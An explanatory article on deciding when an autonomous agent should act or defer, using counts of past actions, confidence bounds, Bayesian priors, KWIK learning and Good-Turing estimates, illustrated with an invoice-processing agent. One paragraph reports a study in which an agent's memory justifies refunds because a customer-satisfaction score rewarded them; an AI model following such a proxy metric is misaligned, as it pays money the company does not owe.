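# Counting past experience to decide when an autonomous agent should act or defer

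## What is a depth-of-experience estimate, and what is it for?

A depth-of-experience estimate is a count of how often an autonomous agent has taken a particular action in a particular kind of situation. Here, an autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The count helps determine whether the agent should repeat the action on its own or defer the decision to somebody else. A low count is a reason to defer, because there is little evidence of what the action does in that situation.

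"Depth of experience" has no fixed technical meaning. The idea comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how to make a sequence of decisions (Li, 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers in that field use the terms "visit counts," "state-action counts" and "support," which are the ones to search for. An action has support in the data when its count is high enough.

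Counting an agent's past experience is useful because the confidence reports of agents built on language models are often poor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats predictability, roughly whether an agent's confidence matches its results, as one of four parts of reliability. Predictability was the weakest of the four, according to *New Paper*, the post that announced the work, and on one benchmark most models' confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance. A log of past actions is a different kind of evidence, and an outsider can check it. How much of it is enough is an open question. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026), a research agenda for agents in business processes, lists as a gap in the field the logged evidence an agent needs before it may act.

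### An agent that processes invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent's possible *actions* are to clear an invoice for payment, hold it, or ask the supplier for a corrected version. The *situation* is the description under which the agent files the case, for example "the order, the goods receipt and the invoice show the same amount" (in reinforcement learning, this is called a state). A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, either one fixed action or a probability for each action. The *outcome* is whatever follows, for example that the right supplier receives the right sum exactly once.

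Records of a real process of this sort are publicly available. ICPM (2019), a conference on process mining (the study of how organisations work from their software logs), released purchasing records from a multinational maker of coatings and paints. They cover 251,734 order lines and 1,595,923 events, with 42 kinds of activity. Some lines require three-way matching, in which the values on the order, the goods receipt and the invoice must agree. If the invoice for such a line arrives before the goods, it is blocked until they arrive. Agreement has to be defined carefully, because a single line for rent may have twelve receipts and twelve invoices, each for a twelfth of the total.

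The table below uses made-up figures for a much smaller log. An action "ended well" if nobody had to reverse or correct it within ninety days.

| Situation | Action | Count N(s,a) | Ended well | Success rate | Action share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts agree (2,000 cases) | Clear for payment | 1,960 | 1,940 | 99% | 98% |
| | Hold | 40 | 38 | 95% | 2% |
| Invoice slightly above the order (1,000 cases) | Clear for payment | 600 | 420 | 70% | 60% |
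| | Hold | 360 | 342 | 95% | 36% |
| | Ask for a corrected invoice | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4% |
| Supplier's first invoice in a foreign currency (3 cases) | Clear for payment | 3 | 2 | 67% | 100% |

### How often, how well, how usual

The *count*, written N(s,a), is the number of recorded times the agent took action a in situation s, and it measures how much evidence there is. The *success record* is the number of those attempts that passed the stated check. The *action share* is N(s,a) divided by N(s), the total number of cases in situation s. It measures how usual the action is in that situation, however small the total.

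In the top row, all of these measures are high, so there is no need to distinguish them. In the lower rows they differ. Clearing a slightly overpriced invoice has a count of 600, but 180 of those payments needed correcting. Asking for a corrected invoice has never gone wrong, but it accounts for only 4% of the actions taken in its situation. Clearing a first foreign-currency invoice has a share of 100%, the highest in the table, but this is based on only three cases.

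The count indicates how much to trust a success rate, so a high count with a bad record is still deep experience. Six hundred attempts with mostly poor results are enough to show that clearing overpriced invoices is a bad idea.

Mistaking share for count has caused problems in real algorithms. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proposed that an agent learning from a fixed log should stick to actions that were likely in the current situation, with a separate correction for rarely seen situations. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested simplified versions of this and related methods on small artificial problems. Methods that used only the action's probability picked up unreliable values from situations that rarely occurred in the data, and often failed to find the best policy. Liu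 and colleagues instead filter on how often the situation and action occur together. In these experiments, they set the cut-off at 10 divided by the sample size, which comes to about ten recorded cases of the pair. The foreign-currency row would fail this test even though it would pass one based on share.

The success record is only as good as the check used to decide whether an action succeeded. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives a customer-service agent a memory of past actions, in which an action counts as a failure if the user's satisfaction score is below 90. One entry justifies a refund on the grounds that refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time. Refunds scored well because customers like them, but the score didn't measure whether the company owed the money.

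Many logs contain no check of whether an action was correct. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) built a simulated agent from the ICPM purchasing records and marked each of its choices correct if it matched the next step in the log. This is a reasonable use of the available data, but it measures conformity with past practice. If clerks habitually cleared overpriced invoices, an agent that did the same would score well. Such a log provides counts and action shares but no success record.

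### The simplest gate

A *gate* is a rule that decides, before each action, whether the agent may act alone. The simplest one uses nothing except the count:

> If N(s,a) ≥ τ, take action a. If N(s,a) < τ, defer.

The number τ is the *support threshold*. To *defer* is to hand the decision to a person, to another model, or to a baseline policy, meaning an existing way of acting with known performance. (An agent that takes no action at all abstains.)

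If τ is 50, the rule allows the agent to clear the table's matching invoices on its own and requires it to pass the foreign-currency invoice to a clerk, as one would hope. But it also allows the agent to clear overpriced invoices, which goes wrong 30% of the time, and requires it to defer before asking for a corrected invoice, which has never gone wrong. The rule is designed to screen out only unfamiliar actions, so a designer who also wants protection against familiar bad ones has to add a condition on the success record, usually through a confidence bound that discounts short records.

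Published gates tend to be variations on this. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) used a little over 6,000 hours of records from 78 children on ECMO, a form of life support for failing hearts or lungs. They sorted the hourly readings into clusters of similar patient states and, for each of four controls, counted how often clinicians had raised it, lowered it or left it alone in each cluster. An action counts as supported if its count reaches a threshold, for which they tried 5, 10 and 15. The learned policy may shift probability only among supported actions, and every unsupported action keeps the frequency with which clinicians used it. The fallback is therefore a statistical summary of what clinicians did, and the system doesn't hand decisions to a clinician. The study used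 only past records, and the software treated no patients.

Pal and Bhattacharya's gate counts the recorded cases of a situation, N(s), and sends the decision to a person if there are too few, if past choices in that situation were too scattered, or if too much money is typically at stake. They measure scatter with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everybody always made the same choice and grows as the choices spread out, and they tried limits from 1 to 3 bits. In the invoice table, entropy is 0.14 bits where the amounts agree and 1.16 bits for overpriced invoices. All three foreign-currency cases went the same way, so their entropy is zero and only the count would send that invoice to a person.

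The results they report in detail use a threshold of 50 cases, compared with 5 to 15 for the children on ECMO. There is no standard number. A person's decision costs more than the agent's, so a lower threshold saves labour, but it also lets the agent make more unsupervised errors. The right threshold therefore depends on how serious an error would be as well as on statistics.

### Future cases have to resemble recorded ones

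Every version of the gate depends on the next case being like the cases in the log. Suppose a fraudster copies a supplier's invoices and changes only the bank details. The amounts still agree, the count is still 1,960, and the agent pays the fraudster. The description of the situation did not include bank details because they had never mattered in the recorded cases.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the recorded cases and the cases the agent now meets. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many safety failures are incorrect behaviour under such a shift, and that shifts are inevitable in sufficiently general settings. If he is right, a gate must account for them from the start. A bare count does this poorly because it can only increase, even when the cases change.

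Even if the environment never changes, a count reflects only part of the uncertainty about an action's outcome. After 600 attempts, the company can be fairly sure that clearing an overpriced invoice goes wrong about three times in ten. It cannot predict whether the next one will, and another 600 attempts filed under the same description would hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. In the foreign-currency row, two good outcomes out of three are compatible with an action that nearly always works and with one that fails more often than not. More cases would soon show which. Uncertainty that more data would reduce is called *epistemic uncertainty*, and this is the part that a count tracks. The usual confidence intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√N (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*), so halving the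 uncertainty takes four times as many cases.

### The same term as bonus and as penalty

Reinforcement learning first put counts to the opposite use. An agent that always repeats what has worked so far may never discover something better, so researchers looked for ways to push it towards the unfamiliar. An early attempt, the Dyna-Q+ algorithm of 1990, rewarded the agent according to how long ago it had last visited a situation, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts. Later methods used the count. The best-known version is the one that Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed. In it, the value V of a situation s is

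V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ · E V(s′) + β/√N(s,a) ]

Here R(s,a) is the average reward recorded so far, E V(s′) is the expected value of the next situation, and γ is the discount on future value. The last term is the *exploration bonus*, scaled by β. It is large for actions with few recorded attempts and shrinks as attempts increase. Bonuses of this kind are still in use; *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies one to language model training.

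Where mistakes are expensive, the sign changes. The agent subtracts β/√N(s,a), and the term becomes a *caution penalty*. The overpriced invoices show how much hangs on this. Take the success rate as the reward, ignore later steps, and set β to 1:

| Action | Success rate | 1/√N | With bonus | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear for payment | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Hold | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
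| Ask for a corrected invoice | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 0.84 |

The agent asks for a corrected invoice with the bonus but holds the invoice with the penalty. Holding has a slightly worse record than asking, but a much longer one. If β is below about 0.47, the agent asks with either the bonus or the penalty. Unlike the gate, the penalty doesn't change abruptly between 49 and 50 cases, but the designer still has to choose β.

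The penalty is used mainly in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try actions out. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that an agent that can experiment will try an action it overrates, get a worse result than expected and correct its estimate, which an agent with only a log cannot do. *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same term to estimates of harm, multiplying an action's recorded harm by 1 + α/√N. With α at 1, the estimated harm doubles for an action with one recorded attempt and rises by 10% for an action with 100.

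At N = 0 the term divides by zero, and the count treats all situations the agent has never met as equally unfamiliar. An invoice one cent above the highest recorded amount gets the same treatment as a demand for payment in a nonexistent currency. This is normal in large domains, where exact situations seldom recur, so Bellemare and colleagues replaced the raw count with a pseudo-count, an estimate that draws on similar situations.

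## How many repetitions are enough to trust an action?

If an action has never failed, the number of attempts needed for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a tolerable limit is roughly three divided by that limit. That comes to about 30 attempts for a limit of 10%, and 300 for 1%. The rule assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of failing. Real records tend to break both assumptions, usually in ways that require more attempts.

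### What a record rules out

Suppose an action failed k times in N recorded attempts. The observed rate k/N estimates the true failure rate p. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that k/N differs from p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), whatever p is. Setting that bound to 5% gives a margin of about 1.36/√N. In the invoice log, clearing overpriced invoices failed in 180 of 600 attempts, so the failure rate is 30%, give or take 5.5 percentage points. Foreign-currency invoices had one failure in three attempts, so the margin is 78 points, too wide to rule out any failure rate.

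Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when failures are rare, because it allows for the most erratic outcomes possible. A record without failures permits an exact calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for N above 30, as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

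| Clean attempts | Exact bound | 3/N | Hoeffding (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 38.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 17.3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 7.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

A gate that trusts an agent after 50 attempts without a failure could still let through one that fails almost 6% of the time. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe their company's gate for the commands that AI agents run, and criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. The plan for *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, applies the rule of three in reverse to show that testers need a few hundred runs of each configuration to claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

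If the record contains failures, the exact upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in N attempts would have a probability of 5%. For overpriced invoices, the bound is 7.2% for asking for a corrected invoice (no failures in 40 attempts) and 7.3% for holding the invoice (18 failures in 360). Holding has the worse record, but having nine times as many attempts almost exactly makes up for it. Holding ranked higher under the caution penalty with β at 1.

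The confidence level and the tolerable failure rate are separate choices. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, makes explicit that the first concerns uncertainty from a limited sample and the second how much risk the operator accepts. They also have very different effects on the number of attempts needed. After 59 attempts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that an action succeeds at least 95% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 90 such attempts, while raising the success rate to 99% instead takes 299.

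### Adding what one believed beforehand

People easily misread the 25.9% as the chance that the eleventh attempt will fail. It is the worst rate that ten clean attempts leave open. Calculating the chance of failure on the next attempt requires an assumption about p before any attempts, which Bayesian statisticians express as a *prior distribution*. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has the same effect as adding a imaginary failures and b imaginary successes to the record. After k failures in N attempts, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) is Beta(a + k, b + N − k), and the chance that the next attempt fails is its mean:

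(a + k) / (a + b + N)

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates as equally likely. After ten attempts without a failure, it gives an expected failure rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. The table compares it with two stronger priors, each equivalent to ten imaginary attempts. The pessimistic prior, Beta(3, 7), starts from an expected failure rate of 30%. The optimistic prior, Beta(0.1, 9.9), starts from 1%.

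| Record | Uniform | Doubtful | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 3 (foreign currency) | 40% | 31% | 8.5% |
| 0 in 10 | 8.3% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 0 in 300 | 0.33% | 0.97% | 0.03% |
| 180 in 600 (overpriced, cleared) | 30.1% | 30.0% | 29.5% |

The prior largely determines the estimate after three attempts but hardly matters after 600. Clean records are a partial exception. As a clean record grows, the gap between the doubtful and hopeful estimates shrinks in percentage points, but the doubtful estimate stays thirty times the hopeful one because, with no failures to add, the numerator is always just a.

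Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that the priors statisticians use to represent ignorance give very different bounds when no failures have been observed. After ten attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior. The paper recommends basing the prior on existing knowledge. In its example, none of 167 patients given a new X-ray contrast agent has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but a prior based on the old agent, which harmed 15 patients in 10,000, lowers it to 0.11%. For the invoices, a comparable prior could come from how often clerks' own payments needed correcting.

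Winkler and colleagues also argue against using the upper bound to make a decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the posterior mean gave 5.3%. The upper bound is a cautious assumption about the test, but using it was not cautious here because it made the illness look less likely.

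### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

Let c be the cost of asking a person and L the loss from a failure. If the person always gets the decision right, asking costs c and acting costs pL on average, so the agent should act only if p is below c/L. Requiring the rule-of-three bound to be below this limit gives

N > 3L/c

Suppose a clerk's check costs €5 and a wrong payment costs €5,000. The wrong payment costs 1,000 times as much as the check, so the agent needs three times that many attempts without a failure, or 3,000, before it acts without asking. A threshold of 50 is right if a failure costs about 17 times as much as asking.

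This formula requires 95% assurance, but minimising the average cost only requires comparing the posterior mean with c/L. When L/c is 1,000, that comparison requires about 1,000 clean attempts under the uniform prior, 90 under the hopeful prior, and 2,990 under the doubtful prior. The 3L/c rule requires 3,000, about as many as a company would need if it had expected the agent to be bad. That seems a reasonable default when nobody has evidence for a more generous prior, but a company with such evidence would run thousands of unnecessary checks by following it.

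More attempts don't always help. Clearing matching invoices failed 20 times in 1,960, a rate of about 1%, with an upper bound of 1.5%. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a check, the limit is 2% and the agent may act. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the limit is 0.1%, and the record already shows that the agent should keep asking. When a loss is unrecoverable, L can be so large that no number of attempts is enough. Taneja and Weber sort commands into 33 classes. For 13 of them, including deleting a repository and reading credentials, a clean record is never enough to let the command run unsupervised.

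Collecting enough clean attempts can require a lot of human review. In Taneja and Weber's system, a person approves each action until the agent has a long enough unbroken run, and any rejection resets the count to zero. An agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 attempts on average to get 59 clean ones in a row, while one that fails 1% of the time needs about 81. The 59 clean attempts were supposed to rule out a 5% failure rate, but an agent with that rate will eventually pass. The 95% confidence applies to a single run of fixed length, not to unlimited retries. Calculating the bound from all attempts, including failures, would at least ensure that earlier failures still count after a retry. Taneja and Weber mention a Beta posterior as an alternative to the reset, but they prefer a rule that an auditor can check by counting.

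Testing many actions creates a similar problem. If a company tests 100 actions whose failure rates are all right at the limit, about five will pass on their first run. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 100 actions fixes this, but raises the requirement from 59 clean attempts to 149 for each action.

### Errors over a long task

A failure rate that looks small for one step may be unacceptable for a whole task. If each step fails 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance of finishing without a failure falls below one half at 69 steps. To keep the risk for 50 steps below 1%, each step may fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. Showing that a step is this reliable takes about 15,000 attempts without a failure, and this must be done for each kind of step.

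The 40% is based on a 1% failure rate, which is only the upper bound for an agent with 300 clean attempts, so it isn't a forecast. Combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 95% level implies, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes about the rule of three. If the 50 steps all repeat the same action, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives a 14% chance of at least one failure.

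Steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or one mistake may cause others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a collection of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. He now thinks the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes inferring this from pooled data. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that last are mostly on easy tasks, and the pooled failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. A company that only needs to decide when an agent may act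 can avoid the question by counting whole tasks as well as steps, because 300 tasks without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate per task, however the steps interact.

### Correlated attempts

Suppose 300 clean payments all went to one supplier, whose invoices use one template. If the agent reads that template correctly once, it will probably do so every time. These payments are therefore a poor guide to how it would read other templates, and the count, N = 300, overstates the evidence.

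Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of N clean attempts becomes

(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(N−1)

When λ equals p, attempts are independent and the chance of N clean attempts reduces to (1 − p)^N. When λ is larger, failures and successes both cluster. For a true failure rate of 5%, the chance of 59 clean attempts is just under 5% if attempts are independent, 20% if λ is 0.5, and 70% if λ is 0.9. Bringing that chance back down to 5% takes 112 attempts if λ is 0.5 and about 560 if λ is 0.9. When λ is 1, every attempt repeats the result of the first, so attempts after the first add no evidence.

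*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor doesn't know λ, which is usually the case, a record without failures can justify less confidence than a record with some. One possible explanation is that a record without failures also fits a system whose failures come in long clusters, the first of which hasn't started yet. A few scattered failures are evidence against such clusters.

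Human approval creates another kind of dependence. If a clerk rejects the agent's bad proposals and the log counts only approved payments, a clean record partly reflects the clerk's judgment. Taneja and Weber concede that their bound applies to the failure rate under review, while the operator needs the rate without review. They know of no way to calculate one from the other using the log alone. A company could get better evidence by logging each proposal before the clerk sees it and counting every rejection as a failure.

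### Known and unknown situations in R-MAX

The reinforcement learning algorithm R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses a count to decide when an agent has enough experience of an action in a given situation. Every combination of situation and action begins as *unknown*, and the agent assumes it will yield the highest possible reward. Once the agent has recorded K outcomes of a combination, it marks the combination as *known*, replaces the assumption with the observed frequencies of what happened next, and recalculates its policy. The agent therefore either does nearly as well as possible or encounters an unknown combination and learns from it.

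Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this works with probability at least 1 − δ if

K = max( ⌈(4nTR/ε)³⌉, ⌈−6 ln³(δ/(6nk²))⌉ ) + 1

where n is the number of situations, k the number of actions, R the maximum reward, ε the error allowed in the average reward, and T the number of steps a good policy needs to get close to its long-run average. (The k is squared because the proof also covers games against an opponent with k actions.) The guarantee is expensive. With three situations, T = 1, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, K is already 1,728,001. SPIBB, a method that returns to a baseline policy when counts are low, also has a threshold formula with a guarantee. The thresholds of 5 to 50 that researchers tried on the ECMO and purchasing records are far smaller than R-MAX's K and carry no such guarantee.

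Like the exploration bonus, R-MAX steers the agent towards the unfamiliar, so it would pay foreign-currency invoices in order to find out what happens.

### Predict accurately or answer "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, kept the division into known and unknown but dropped the optimism. Their framework, KWIK, applies to any learner that receives a series of inputs and must predict an output for each. An opponent may choose the inputs. For each one, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know," in which case it gets to observe the output, possibly with noise. A class of problems is KWIK-learnable if a learner can meet two conditions:

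- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes in the whole run is within ε of the truth.
- The number of times it answers "I don't know" never exceeds a fixed bound B(ε, δ), which should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The first condition prevents guessing, and the second prevents the learner from deferring forever.

The simplest noisy example is a biased coin, which here can stand for one action in one situation with an unknown failure rate. The learner answers "I don't know" while a clerk handles the cases and it records the outcomes. After enough of them, it predicts the observed rate from then on. By Hoeffding's inequality, enough is

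B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)

which is 738 cases for ε = δ = 0.05. This is far more than the 59 clean attempts above because the learner has to estimate the rate accurately whatever it is, while a gate only needs to know that the rate is below a limit. To learn several rates at once, the learner divides δ among them. The six combinations in the invoice table then need 1,097 cases each. Li and colleagues note that the most efficient reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, R-MAX included, did essentially this for every combination of situation, action and next situation.

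Counting each case separately is often the slowest way to learn. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one particular patron is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons, a learner that memorises the outcome for every possible group may have to answer "I don't know" 1,024 times. A learner that is given the rule and only has to identify the two patrons gives that answer at most 90 times.

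However, never guessing can require many deferrals. For some simple logical rules with n conditions, the number of times a KWIK learner must defer can grow exponentially with n, while a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case in which a mistake has infinite cost and abstaining has finite cost, and mentions a relaxed version that allows a fixed number of mistakes. For most invoices, L is large but finite, so the relaxed version is closer to what a company needs.

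KWIK's accuracy guarantee also requires the truth to be among the possibilities the learner considers, which for the coin means that the failure rate must stay fixed. Li and colleagues left the case where this requirement fails as an open problem. A learner that stops both asking and checking outcomes after 738 cases will keep predicting the old rate after the real one has changed.

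## How much of what the agent will meet has it hardly ever seen?

The number of kinds of situation that an agent has logged exactly once gives a good estimate of how often it will meet new kinds. If there are f₁ such kinds among n records, the probability that the next case is of a kind missing from the log is about f₁/n. For example, if 60 of an agent's 1,000 logged decisions were the only ones of their kind, about 6% of coming cases will be new to it. A small extension of this calculation gives the share of cases that a gate will defer, which is useful for a company to know before switching the gate on.

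Statisticians call the method *Good-Turing estimation*. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it during the Second World War while working on the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to facts that occur only once in a model's training data.

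### Why one-offs predict novelties

We can estimate how often the next case will be of a new kind by treating each record in the log as if it had just arrived and comparing it with the other 999. Of the 1,000 records, 60 have no other record of the same kind, so the estimate is 6%. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain the estimate this way in *Just Wing It*. Each comparison uses a log that is one record short, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n for a log of n records.

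The calculation works without a list of possible situations. Laplace's older method adds a constant to every count, much as a Beta prior adds imaginary attempts, and it requires knowing how many unseen kinds there are.

For the least favourable mix of situations, the expected squared error of the Good-Turing estimate from n records is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). The typical error, its square root, is therefore about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 records and 20 points for 15. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. The true value in the example is 21%, but the estimate was this close partly by luck.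 If one of the eight "Saudi Arabia" answers had been a second "Qatar", the estimate would have been 13%. Their remedy pulls the estimate towards 50% when meanings that occurred once account for much of the observed probability. This makes the estimate steadier but adds no information about the unseen cases.

An error of 2.5 points is tolerable when the estimate is 6%, but too large for a company that needs to know whether novelties make up 0.1% of its cases or 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator can guarantee a small *relative* error without assumptions about the distribution. The company can instead fix its list of known kinds and check the next 3,000 cases against it. If none of them is new, the rule of three puts the probability of a new kind below 0.1%.

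### From never seen to barely seen

A gate with a threshold of 5 also defers situations that the agent has met one to four times. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use that name for the total probability of all situations below the threshold:

B(τ) = sum of P(s) over all situations s with N(s) < τ

At τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting a new kind. Statisticians already knew the general quantity as the "small-count probability", the name Pananjady and colleagues use.

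Removing one record at a time works here too. If a kind has r records and one of them plays the part of the next case, r − 1 remain in the log. That case falls below the threshold if r − 1 < τ, which is the same as r ≤ τ. With f_r kinds that occur exactly r times, there are r·f_r such records, so the Good-Turing estimate is

B_GT(τ) = (1·f₁ + 2·f₂ + … + τ·f_τ) / n

The obvious alternative is the *plug-in* estimate. It takes each kind's share of the log, N(s)/n, as its true probability, and adds up the shares of all kinds with fewer than τ records:

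B_PI(τ) = (1·f₁ + 2·f₂ + … + (τ−1)·f_(τ−1)) / n

The plug-in sum stops one term earlier. At τ = 1 it has no terms and gives zero, because a kind without records has no share of the log. Using it at that threshold assumes that the agent will never meet a new kind. The table shows both estimates for a made-up log of 1,000 invoices.

| Times seen, r | Kinds, f_r | Records, r·f_r | Plug-in at τ = r | Good-Turing at τ = r |
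|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 15.5% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 19.5% | 23.5% |

With a threshold of 5, the company should expect the gate to send about 235 of the next 1,000 invoices to a clerk, which costs €1,175 at €5 a check. The plug-in estimate is 195 invoices. Both figures assume that the log doesn't change. If the company adds the clerk's decisions to the log, counts rise and the gate defers less often.

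A company can use the same tallies to forecast how many new kinds will turn up. A formula by Good and Toulmin, which Vipulanandan and colleagues use as a baseline, estimates this number as t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …, where t is the number of coming cases divided by n. For the next 100 invoices, t is 0.1 and the estimate is 5.8 new kinds. The formula can become unstable once t exceeds 1, so a company shouldn't use it to forecast over more cases than its log contains.

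The plug-in estimate is better for common situations. Suppose one kind accounts for 500 of the 1,000 invoices. Good-Turing estimates the probability of kinds seen exactly 500 times from the number of kinds seen 501 times. There are none, so it gives zero, while the plug-in estimate gives a sensible 50%. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) therefore uses a Good-Turing-type estimate for rare kinds and the plug-in estimate above a certain count. Blind-spot mass concerns the rare kinds, where the plug-in estimate tends to be too low.

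### Wearable sensors and hospital admissions

Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass on movement data and hospital records. Part of the movement data came from PAMAP2, a public set of recordings from sensors on people's hands, chests and ankles. The team cut two people's recordings into 1,533 five-second windows. Describing each window only by its activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six bins, raised this to 44, and then adding the intensity of movement, in three bins, raised it to 78. Blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, which was almost inevitable because splitting a kind leaves fewer windows in each part.

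The paper's headline figure, a blind-spot mass of about 95% at a threshold of 5, comes from two other datasets. The first is 1,674 windows of data from an industry partner's wearable devices, which the team sorted into finer bins than they had used for PAMAP2. The second is 275 hospital admissions, which they grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. The blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both. Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

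The methods section of *Blind-Spot Mass* states that all its results use plug-in probabilities, although the abstract attributes these figures to Good-Turing estimation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, also describes the procedure as Good-Turing estimation. At 95% this makes little difference, since the Good-Turing figure could only be higher. But a plug-in figure at threshold 5 is the share of records whose kind has at most four records, so we can work backwards from the published numbers.

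In PAMAP2, 78 kinds with at most four records each can cover at most 312 of the 1,533 windows, or 20%, so refining the 14 kinds into 78 cannot put 95% of windows in such rare kinds. To reach 95% in the industry partner's data, the finer bins must have split the 1,674 windows of 12 activities into about 400 kinds or more, with around four windows per kind. In the hospital data, 261 of the 275 admissions must have had a diagnosis that occurred at most four times. The other 14 admissions are enough for at most two diagnoses that occurred five or more times.

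With so few records per kind, a figure near 95% is unsurprising and can arise without a long tail of rare conditions. If a hospital had 200 equally common diagnoses, a random sample of 275 admissions would average fewer than 1.4 per diagnosis, and the plug-in figure at threshold 5 would be about 95%. With 2,750 admissions, it would be below 0.1%.

If there is a long tail, more data helps much less. Suppose the probability of a kind of case falls with the square of its rank. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI systems, gives a scaling law under which the number of distinct kinds found in n cases then grows only as √n. The probability that the next case is of a new kind is the rate at which this number grows, so it shrinks as 1/√n, and ten times the data reduces it only by a factor of about three. A company can't tell from one sample of 275 whether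 it faces a long tail, but it can find out by recomputing its blind-spot mass as the log grows.

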